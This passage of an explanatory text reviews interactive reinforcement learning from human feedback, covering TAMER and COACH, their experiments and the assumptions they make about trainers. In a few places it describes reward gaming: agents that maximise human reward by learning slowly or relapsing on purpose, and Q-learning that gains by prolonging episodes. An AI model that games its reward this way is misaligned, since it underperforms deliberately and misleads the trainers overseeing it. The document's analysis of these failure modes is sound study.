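| Actions during training | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in total actions with undo. The two experiments had very different baselines, so the figures don't show which change helped more.

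The gains from guidance are large, but they come from letting the trainer send a more informative kind of message. A yellow square around the eggs rules out most of what Sophie might do next. The result shows that people can and will give useful directions, but not that a better interpretation of the reward signal alone would have helped as much. Undo tests interpretation better, because the trainer sends the same signals as before and only the agent's response differs.

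The third change was meant to show trainers when Sophie needed help. Before acting, she looked for one second at the object of each action she rated about equally good. When she was sure of herself she acted quickly, and when she was undecided she visibly looked around. More than 75 people played the online version of the game in which Thomaz tested this. She compared trainers who saw the gaze with trainers who could give guidance but did not see it, and measured how often they gave guidance. When Sophie had three or more equally good options, guidance rose from 36 to 48 per cent. When she had three or fewer, it fell from 85 to 79 per cent. (Cases with exactly three options count in both groups.)

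This is a modest improvement in the timing of people's help, and the comparison does not measure whether Sophie learned faster. The gaze behaviour also made her wait longer when she had more options, so trainers had more time to step in when she was uncertain. Some of the effect may come from this delay rather than from the information in her gaze.

Other researchers later dealt with anticipation by adding buttons. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes an interface with one pair of buttons for what the agent has done and another for what it signals it will do next. A trainer can then approve or veto an action in advance, and the pair of buttons used shows whether the feedback is about a past or an intended action.

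### How people differ from a reward function

Treating human reward as ordinary reward can work. Seventeen of Sophie's 18 trainers succeeded with unmodified Q-learning. In a more practical setting, Pilarski and colleagues (2011) trained a controller to move a simulated prosthetic arm in response to electrical signals from a person's muscles. They used a standard *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the program chooses movements while another learns to predict future reward. Occasional reward from a person was enough to produce a working controller. The task probably helped, because a trainer can see at once whether an arm is moving as intended and has no long sequence of steps to hint at in advance.

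Human reward can violate Q-learning's assumption that a state-action pair earns the same reward, at least on average, every time the agent visits it. Q-learning depends on this because each estimate blends the rewards from many visits. A trainer's early reward for picking up the flour may be encouragement, a later one may be a hint about the eggs, and the silence after that may mean that Sophie has got it right. A blend of these three doesn't measure how good it is to pick up the flour. More data won't fix this, since the signal changes as the agent improves.

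Maximising such a signal is also a doubtful goal for an agent. Isbell and colleagues stopped using average reward to measure success because it fell while Cobot was learning what User M wanted. But reinforcement learning algorithms, including Cobot's, are designed to increase total reward over time. If a trainer rewards progress and stops giving feedback once the agent has learned, an agent collects the most reward by learning slowly, or by relapsing and letting the trainer correct it again.

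## Human reward as a label on the last action: TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which an agent learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent ignores any human reward that might come later, so it doesn't try to maximize the total over time.

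### Why an agent might safely ignore the future

In checkers, a typical task reward is 0 until the game ends, so an agent that loses must work out which of its moves was the mistake. Knox and colleagues point out that a person watching the game may punish a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because the person knows where it will lead. That punishment already reflects the move's future consequences, so an agent that added expected future human reward to it would count them twice.

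*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* reduces the argument to two claims about people. Their signal contains their full judgement of a behaviour, and it is delayed only by the time they take to form and send that judgement. If both claims hold, a press is a label on a recent state-action pair, and the agent's task is *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples that come with answers, as a spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. For TAMER, each example is a state-action pair and the answer is the number h, so the task is *regression*, the prediction of a number.

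Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has a reward function H(s, a), the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate, Ĥ, and in each state takes the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a). Knox and Stone note that even if its values are inaccurate, the agent behaves as it would with H itself as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order. This helps because a short session of small updates may never bring the predictions up to the trainer's actual values.

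The Q-learning formula gives the same rule if h replaces r and γ is 0:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [h − Q(s, a)]

Without a future term, the action value is just a prediction of human reward. Unlike Sophie, a TAMER agent doesn't pass credit back to earlier actions. A trainer who wants the agent to turn towards the flour has to reward the turn itself.

Knox and colleagues also tried predicting reward from the state alone, but the agent did not noticeably learn. They explain that a trainer would then have to rank every state against every other. With state-action pairs, the trainer only has to make sure that the best action in each state ranks highest.

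### The algorithm

A basic TAMER agent repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. It reads h, the trainer's signal since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts its own prediction for the last action from h. The difference is the error, and the agent adjusts its model to make the error smaller.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
4. It predicts the human reward for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

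This version is for slow tasks, where the trainer can judge each action before the next one ends. For fast tasks, Knox and Stone spread each reward signal over several recent actions.

The agent skips silent steps because silence is ambiguous. Under Q-learning, silence lowered Sophie's estimate for picking up the flour, but a TAMER agent's estimate would have stayed the same. However, a TAMER agent also learns nothing when a trainer stays silent on purpose. *Learning Something from Nothing* reports user studies in which trainers followed different strategies and didn't always respond to an action.

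Because the agent keeps a model of the trainer, it can keep working after the trainer leaves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods to resemble modern RLHF, because TAMER also learns a reward model from human judgements and uses it to choose actions. A later extension, Deep TAMER, replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network.

A TAMER agent can learn while acting *greedily*, which means always taking the action with the highest predicted human reward. Reinforcement learners usually take some actions at random, because otherwise they might settle on the first thing that works. A TAMER agent can do without random actions because the trainer can punish bad choices. Each punishment lowers the prediction for that action, and once another action has a higher prediction, the agent tries that instead. This works only if the trainer knows that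 something better exists. Knox and Stone concede that an agent needs another way to explore if there are useful actions the trainer hasn't thought of or can't evaluate.

It also depends on the trainer being willing to punish. Suppose every action in a state starts with a prediction of 0 and the agent tries a mediocre one. If the trainer gives it +1, the agent will repeat that action every time it returns to the state, without trying the others, unless the trainer starts punishing it or rewards elsewhere change the predictions.

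Programmers can easily convert an existing reinforcement learner to TAMER. Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* gives the steps for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces r with h, makes action choice greedy, skips updates when h is 0, removes the mechanism that spreads credit over earlier actions, and considers lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or less.

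### Two updates by hand

Tetris was the first task Knox and Stone tried. Pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a grid, and a row disappears when the player fills it. The game ends when the pile reaches the top. The grid has 10 columns and 20 rows, which allows more than 2²⁰⁰ states, so an agent will hardly ever see the same one twice and has to generalise from one board to another.

TAMER did this with a *linear model*. The program calculates how each placement changes certain features of the board, multiplies each change by a weight, and adds the results. The agent used 22 features, including the height of every column, but two are enough to show the arithmetic: the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them) and the height of the tallest column.

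Ĥ = w₁ × (change in holes) + w₂ × (change in height)

Both weights start at 0. The learning rate here is 0.1, larger than in the real agents, to keep the numbers readable.

The agent drops a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one. Its prediction was 0, and the trainer presses the negative key, so h = −1 and the error is −1 − 0 = −1. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error times the feature:

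w₁ = 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2

w₂ = 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1

One press has now changed the prediction for every placement that affects holes or height, on any board. Suppose the next piece can go in two places. One creates a hole without adding height, for a prediction of −0.2. The other adds one to the height without creating a hole, for a prediction of −0.1. The agent picks the second, and the trainer presses the positive key. The error is 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, and the new weights are:

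w₁ = −0.2 + 0.1 × 1.1 × 0 = −0.2

w₂ = −0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.01

The trainer probably approved because the piece left no hole. But the change in holes was zero, so the update left the weight on holes unchanged and credited only height. The agent will now build the pile higher when it could keep it level. When it does, another negative press makes the error −1.01 and lowers w₂ to about −0.09, so level placements score higher again. The model often credits a single press to the wrong feature in this way, and the trainer corrects the result by reacting to what the agent does next.

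### Nine people teach Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
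|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, which learns values | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are forms of *policy search*, which tries many versions of a policy and keeps the better ones without predicting reward or value. The best of these methods eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents, after a thousand times as many games. One abandoned version of RRL-KBR came fairly close to TAMER's early learning speed, clearing about 42 lines in its third game, but it lost this ability by the fifth.

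The table counts only the agent's games, but each trainer had already practised on two earlier agents. The instructions also included advice on training strategy, such as punishing anything connected with a bad habit and heavily rewarding a long-awaited move. The AI students were also competing for a bottle of Russian vodka or a dinner. Most importantly, the trainers already knew what a good Tetris position looks like, while the other algorithms had to discover it. So the experiment shows that people could pass a useful part of their knowledge to an agent within three games using only two keys, but not that TAMER would learn faster than the other methods from the same information.

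Nine agents are also a small sample for a game that depends so much on luck. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which alone added about 90 lines to the average for that game. Knox and Stone attribute the high score to chance, because most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of game five, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

It is not clear why the agents stopped improving so early. Some of the far better players used the same features and kind of linear model. Knox and Stone suspect the cause is the update method, which adjusts the weights a little after every press with a fixed learning rate. They also suggest that 22 weights may be enough to describe a good policy but too few to predict a trainer's reward.

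### Nineteen people teach a car to climb

In Mountain Car, the valley task described earlier, the car acts too fast for a person to judge each action. The program therefore divided the credit for each press among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one trip to the top. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice and reported results for the other two.

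This time they ran the competing algorithm themselves, a version of Sarsa that used the same features as TAMER and learned from a task reward of −1 per time step. They tuned its settings once for the highest total reward over 3 episodes and once for the highest over 20, and called the resulting agents Sarsa-3 and Sarsa-20.

On average, the TAMER agents reached the top faster than Sarsa-3 throughout. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, and then the two performed about equally well. Over all 20 episodes, TAMER took less total time than either Sarsa agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

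Performance depended considerably on the trainer. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. The gap between these groups probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers using the same runs they plotted, so luck partly determined who was in each group.

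The comparison with Sarsa is in one respect a tougher test of TAMER than the Tetris comparison, because Sarsa's 20 episodes exclude the test runs from at least fifty rounds of tuning. But the human trainers prepared too. According to the instructions for AI students, they first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, so the experiment doesn't test whether someone who can't do a task can still teach it. The instructions also included a warning not to reward an action that the trainer expected but hadn't yet seen. Most of Sophie's trainers had given such rewards, which TAMER would have credited to the wrong action.

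Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy after very few attempts, but that well-tuned autonomous agents eventually do better. They proposed using human reward early and task reward for fine-tuning.

### A robot learns to throw a tantrum

The 2013 study moved TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot at MIT. Knox, the only trainer, carried an object around the room and held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Its state consisted of two numbers, the distance to the object and the angle to it. Knox taught it five behaviours, and changed nothing in the algorithm from one to the next:

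| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 |

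To predict the reward for an action, the program found the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken that action and averaged their rewards. It reduced each reward towards zero, with a larger reduction for less similar situations. Without this, a few early punishments for turning left in one place could have stopped Nexi from turning left anywhere.

*Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists eight sessions, five of which succeeded. All three failures were early attempts at magnetic control, which Knox later taught successfully. Nearly every failed session in the study failed because the program was recording a different situation from the one Knox was judging.

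Most often, the object had moved out of range of the cameras that tracked it. The program kept using the object's last known position, so when Knox rewarded Nexi for turning towards the object, the program stored the reward under the wrong position. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this, and training then succeeded for the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after the program chose a new action, so the program could credit a quick press to the wrong action. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, to give the trainer time to see what was happening.

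The later behaviours took much less time than "go to", but by then Knox had the alarm, another half day of practice and a training strategy he considered better, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed. The study shows that live reward can teach a physical robot several different behaviours. Knox, who invented the method, was the only trainer, so the study doesn't show how well other people would do.

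### What TAMER assumes about trainers

TAMER needs a trainer who can recognize the effects of the agent's actions. Nexi's alarm dealt with one simple case of this problem, but a trainer can also misjudge an action whose effects are hidden or come much later. A beginner at checkers won't punish a move that loses the game ten turns later, and the agent has no other way to learn that the move was bad. Knox and Stone acknowledged in 2009 that such tasks might require changes to the method.

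The program must also have access to whatever the trainer is reacting to. Cobot's User O objected to roll calls mainly when there had been too many. A TAMER agent could learn this only if its description of the state included the number of recent roll calls.

Another assumption is that the labels are mostly right, but people's tendency to give praise puts this in doubt. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, yet participants gave on average 1.71 times as much praise as blame when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 times as much when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Some participants encouraged the robot or said it "is trying his best".

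Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this by randomly changing some positive signals to negative when a trainer seemed too generous. In a small grid game, this raised the agent's scores when the feedback was too positive. But their method identified overly generous trainers by comparing the feedback with a task reward, and one of the main reasons to use TAMER is that it doesn't need one.

The trainer's judgement should also stay the same over time, because the agent is estimating a single function H. Knox and Stone never believed that it would. Knox and colleagues expect trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, as a dog trainer does when shaping a trick. They also noticed that trainers seldom have one exact policy in mind. Most accept a range of behaviour, which may widen when they get bored or narrow when the agent does better than expected. They offered these points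 as conjectures, with Cobot's declining feedback as their main evidence.

TAMER handles changes in the trainer's standards by updating its model a little at a time, so that recent presses gradually outweigh old ones. This should work if the standards change slowly and the trainer keeps pressing. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) instead compares scores only with others from the same short stretch of time and learns which behaviour the trainer preferred, so a score from the first minute doesn't have to mean the same as one from the tenth.

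Standards that rise because the agent has improved are harder to handle. A Tetris trainer used to good play may punish a placement they would have praised in the first game. The trainer means "worse than what you usually do", but TAMER records the feedback as "bad" and lowers its prediction for similar placements, even on boards where nothing better is available. According to Bahrpeyma, research from 2017 showed that human feedback depends on the agent's current policy. If so, a TAMER agent could lose a skill it had learned. Knox and Stone reported in 2009 that this clearly didn't happen in Tetris, but their evidence came from an agent that one of them had trained. Most of the nine trainers couldn't provide such evidence because they had stopped giving feedback once their agents played well enough.

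## Human reward as a verdict relative to current behaviour: COACH

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that the feedback on an action changes with how well the agent has been behaving. They also built an algorithm for trainers who give feedback this way, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

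Cobot's users had given less feedback as it learned, but they may have been tired or bored. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for feedback that switched between praise and punishment, because fatigue could not explain such a switch.

### Three dogs with different pasts

People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. Wang (2020) describes the set-up most fully, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. The dog stood in a grid of two rows and five columns and had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green cells. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step left, away from the goal. A "good" dog took the shortest safe route.

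Participants were told that their dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good after earlier training, and saw examples of each. They then watched three episodes and rated every step on a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The program recorded the ratings as numbers from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

The experimenters had scripted the dog, so it ignored the ratings. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third it was alright for everyone. The test was the rating of the first step in that third episode, which was the same step in all three groups:

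| Behaviour in episodes 1 and 2 | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05 |

The group that had seen a bad dog differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other. The figures are the same in the January 2017 preprint and the conference paper, which renames the groups "improving", "steady" and "degrading". Neither version gives the number of participants, but a rough estimate from the means, standard deviations and test results is 15 to 20 people per group.

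The experiment is good evidence that people take an agent's past into account, because fatigue might make a trainer give less feedback but would not easily make them switch from punishment to praise. It is weaker evidence about how they take the past into account. A trainer whose dog took the same detour three times had also seen it ignore two rounds of feedback, and may have punished it for that.

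### Why the advantage resembles a trainer's feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback is close to the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the average return the agent gets from state s under its current policy. They point out that the advantage reproduces three habits that professional animal trainers learn on purpose:

- *Diminishing returns*: the trainer gives less praise for a good action as the agent adopts it.
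- *Differential feedback*: the trainer gives more praise for a large improvement than for a small one.
- *Policy shaping*: the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the agent can do better. (This is a training strategy, unrelated to the paper of the same name by Griffith and colleagues.)

The preprint's argument for this uses three actions and is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the first steps of the bad, alright and good routes have action values of 0, 5 and 10, and the dog's behaviour in every other cell stays the same. Early in training, the dog takes these steps with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average return is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5, and subtracting 1.5 from each action value gives the first row below.

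| Stage | Probabilities (bad, alright, good) | Average return | Advantage of bad | Advantage of alright | Advantage of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +8.5 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

Praise for the good step shrinks from 8.5 to 0.5 as the dog learns it. In the first row, the good step earns more than twice the praise of the alright one. The alright step earns praise early, nothing in the middle and punishment at the end, although its consequences have not changed. Once the dog always takes the good step, no action has a positive advantage, so a trainer who followed the formula exactly would punish mistakes and never give praise.

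Wang gives an everyday case: a B pleases a student who usually gets a C but disappoints one who usually gets an A+.

With the same numbers, the advantage of the alright step in the experiment would be +5 if the dog had always been bad, 0 if it had always been alright, and −5 if it had always been good. Participants rewarded the dog that had been bad and punished the one that had been good, as the advantage predicts. But they also punished the dog that had always been alright, even though the advantage there was 0. They may have compared it with the good dog they had seen in the examples, or with the route they would have taken themselves. So people's feedback depends on the agent's policy, but it isn't simply the advantage.

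### Is the comparison useful or a bias?

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, found a similar effect in a much larger study but drew a less favourable conclusion. They recruited 900 people across six experiments to rate recordings of agents playing Atari games from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated a moderately good player higher if they had just watched a poor one, and lower if they had just watched an expert. The effect was absent in one version of the Pong experiment, where the player being rated was already well trained and probably hard to tell from the expert.

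Ramesh and colleagues call this a *contrast effect*, a bias in which a judgement shifts away from whatever came just before. It also affects judges of Olympic gymnastics. To estimate the harm to training, they trained agents on the games' own rewards, multiplied by a factor that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In Breakout, the average score at the end of training fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the factor shrank exponentially with every new high score. When the factor shrank linearly and only once, halfway through training, the average score rose instead, to 40.9.

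These agents treated the shrinking signal as reward to maximise, so the result casts doubt on Cobot's interpretation of feedback, not on COACH's. But the rating experiments raise a problem for COACH. The advantage measures an action against the agent's average under its current policy, while a trainer influenced by a contrast effect compares it with whatever they saw last. Agents often have a lucky episode followed by an ordinary one, and a trainer who has just seen the lucky one may punish actions that are no worse than usual.

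### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

COACH adjusts the policy directly, and doesn't predict human reward or add it up. It is based on *policy-gradient* methods. The policy π(s, a) gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and a list of adjustable numbers, θ, determines these probabilities. If ρ is the expected discounted return, the agent should change θ in whichever direction raises ρ fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇ρ. A standard theorem gives it as

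∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The formula raises the probability of actions with high values at the expense of the others.

An agent can't compute this sum, because it tries only one action at a time. But it picks each action with probability π(s, a), so it can use the action it took as a sample, and divide by π(s, a) so that common actions don't count for more just because they come up more often. The update after one step is then

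Δθ = α Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

with α as the learning rate.

The update still works on average if we subtract from Q any number that depends only on the state. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the subtracted number cancels. Subtracting V(s) turns Q into the advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic method, like the one that Pilarski and colleagues used for the prosthetic arm, a part of the program called the critic estimates the advantage from the rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and used the trainer's signal instead:

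Δθ = α h ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose the frog beside the water has one preference number for stepping forward and one for bumping into the wall, both zero. It turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference, so each action starts at 50 per cent. With α = 1, a press of +1 after a step forward raises that preference by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, so the frog steps forward 73 per cent of the time. A second +1 for stepping forward raises this to 82 per cent. If the trainer gives no feedback, the preferences stay the same, whether the trainer is satisfied or absent. Of the algorithms described so far, this is the closest to the animal trainer's idea of reinforcement, because a positive press always makes the action it is credited to more likely.

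The cancellation also partly protects COACH from generous trainers. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every action in a state, the bonus has no effect on average, as long as the program credits each press to a single action. In a short session, though, the bonus may not average out, and early praise for a mediocre action could lead the agent to settle on it before trying anything better.

Real-time COACH, the version that works with a live trainer, also accounts for the trainer's reaction time and uses eligibility traces to spread each feedback signal over earlier actions. A later version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network.

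### Three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in an eight-by-five grid, using a program as the trainer. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

When the program gave an ordinary task reward, +5 at the goal and −1 for forbidden cells, Q-learning did best and TAMER could fail to learn. COACH did badly unless it had an eligibility trace to credit earlier steps with the reward. When the program labelled each action by whether it matched the best policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning did poorly because it could collect more reward by delaying the end of the episode. When the program gave the exact advantage under the agent's current policy, COACH did best. Q-learning was still failing after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of its runs, and TAMER never improved in 29 per cent of its runs.

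As expected, each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Only COACH performed reasonably well with all three kinds, which matters if a designer can't know which kind a trainer will give. But the "TAMER" in this comparison was a simplified version that added up the rewards for each action, whereas Knox and Stone's original algorithm corrects a prediction, so the 29 per cent failure rate may not apply to the original.

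### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The test with a real trainer used a wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose whether to go forward, go backward, turn one way, turn the other or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot's program picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top from the camera image, but the trainer couldn't see what it had detected. The settings were the same for all five behaviours:

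| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from a near ball, turn away from a distant one | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

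With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. Nexi's behaviours had all taken longer, but the robots, sensors and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

The trainer taught cylinder navigation by luring: first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressing +4 when it arrived. The program applied +4 to a much longer stretch of past actions than +1, so this one press strengthened turning to face the cylinder, moving towards it and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder with no ball in sight. This longer stretch was enough for COACH to learn from a lure without the special rule that Blumberg's animated dog had needed.

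TAMER had no such button. It credited each press to the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so its failure with the lure reflects its short credit window and is not evidence against treating presses as labels. "Alternate" tests the two readings better. The trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. By the end of the second lesson, the TAMER robot had forgotten part of the first and drifted off course on its way to the ball.

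MacGlashan and colleagues call these results qualitative and don't report how many attempts they made. The only trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used diminishing and differential feedback, which suit COACH better than TAMER. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly on a real robot from a trainer who knows how to use it, but it didn't test COACH with newcomers.

### How praise can make TAMER forget

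To explain the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When the trainer showed the robot both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

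Invented numbers show why. Suppose that with both objects in view TAMER predicts a reward of 3 for staying and 2 for moving, and that its learning rate is 0.6. It stays, and the trainer sends +1. TAMER had expected 3, so the error is 1 − 3 = −2, and the new prediction for staying is

3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 1.8

This is below the 2 it predicts for moving, so it moves. The trainer meant that the action was still right, but the program recorded the action as worth only 1.

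If COACH started with preferences of 3 and 2, it would stay 73 per cent of the time. The same press at the same learning rate would raise this to 79 per cent. COACH compares each signal with zero rather than with an expected amount of praise, so praise cannot count against an action by being less than expected.

The example depends on a high learning rate and on a trainer who gives less praise over time. Knox and Stone advise a rate of 0.01 or less, at which one press would lower the prediction only from 3 to 2.98. But if nothing else changed, the robot would still end up moving forward after 69 such presses, so a low rate only delays the problem. A trainer could avoid it by praising just as strongly every time, or by saying nothing, since a basic TAMER agent ignores silence. The dog experiment suggests that many people wouldn't praise steadily without being told to.

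### What the convergence proof requires

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee. If the trainer's signal equals Q or the advantage on average, the updates follow the gradient of the expected return, and the policy settles at a *local optimum*, which no small change can improve. A very different policy may still be much better.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who gave this signal would have to "peer inside" the agent and observe its policy. Instead, the trainer guesses the policy from the agent's behaviour. Misjudging how well the agent does on average in a state does little harm, because an error that is the same for every action cancels. The harmful errors are in the differences between actions, which depend on what the agent would do next. For example, a trainer who hasn't noticed that the agent usually gets stuck in a particular corner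 may praise a turn towards it, because that turn would be good for a competent agent.

The signal must also be the right size. A person whose controller sends only +1, +4 and −1 can show which actions are better than usual, but only roughly by how much. The TurtleBot also ran a faster variant that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. The proof is a good reason to choose this form of update, but it doesn't guarantee that a person with a Wii controller will train a robot well.

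Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens when trainers give something other than the advantage. They considered three kinds of signal:

- *Reward feedback* is the immediate task reward for the last action.
- *Policy feedback* is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind, and 0 otherwise.
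- *Advantage feedback* is the advantage under the agent's current policy.

Their main objection is that COACH leaves out the discount factor. In their example, an agent in the middle of a row of five states can go right for a reward of 10, or left for a reward of 4 and then another of 10. With discount factor γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better than going right only if γ is above 0.6. An agent that ignores γ goes left even when the designer cares mostly about immediate reward.

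This example is less damaging than it looks, because an eligibility trace that fades at rate γ would scale down the later reward and correct the choice. Shah and colleagues reply that the discount factor also gives less weight to states the agent reaches later, which a trace can't do. Nota (2019) shows in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that without this weighting, the updates need not be the gradient of any function, so it may be impossible to say what the agent is maximising. In one constructed case, they lead to the worst possible policy. COACH omits this weighting, as do many widely used policy-gradient methods.

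Shah and colleagues' own version, E-COACH (for "episodic"), multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and credits each signal equally to every earlier action in the episode. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the updates add up to those of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. With policy feedback, the agent scores highest by matching the trainer's policy at every step. With advantage feedback, the later signals credited to an early action cancel on average, because the advantage averages zero under the agent's own policy.

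The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent can't gain by making an episode last longer, but in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, Q-learning did gain this way from a similar signal. Shah and colleagues also tested the algorithms in a ten-by-ten grid, again with a program as the trainer. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback, badly with reward feedback, and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

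The paper is inconsistent about the original COACH. In the abstract, Shah and colleagues list advantage feedback among the cases where COACH can do badly, but in their analysis they conclude that it should converge with such feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued. The criticism is therefore best supported for reward feedback. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that people don't typically give reward feedback, which makes the weakness less important in practice.

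### Signals that change as the agent learns

In the 2026 framework paper, Bahrpeyma extends the argument beyond human trainers. Programmers often give an agent extra rewards that change during training, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which shrinks as they become familiar, or a bonus calculated from the agent's estimates of how good each state is. Bahrpeyma argues that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. If so, treating such signals as rewards might make learning unstable, for the same reason that treating a trainer's praise as reward does.

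He presents this as an open question, but replacing h with a novelty bonus in COACH's update would not give the agent a verdict on its actions. An advantage averages zero under the current policy and is negative for actions that are worse than usual. A novelty bonus is never negative, and it shrinks with familiarity whether or not the agent has become better at the task. Like human feedback, it does give the same action different amounts at different times, which is enough to disrupt an algorithm that expects a fixed reward.

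## Human reward as evidence of which action is correct: Advise and SABL

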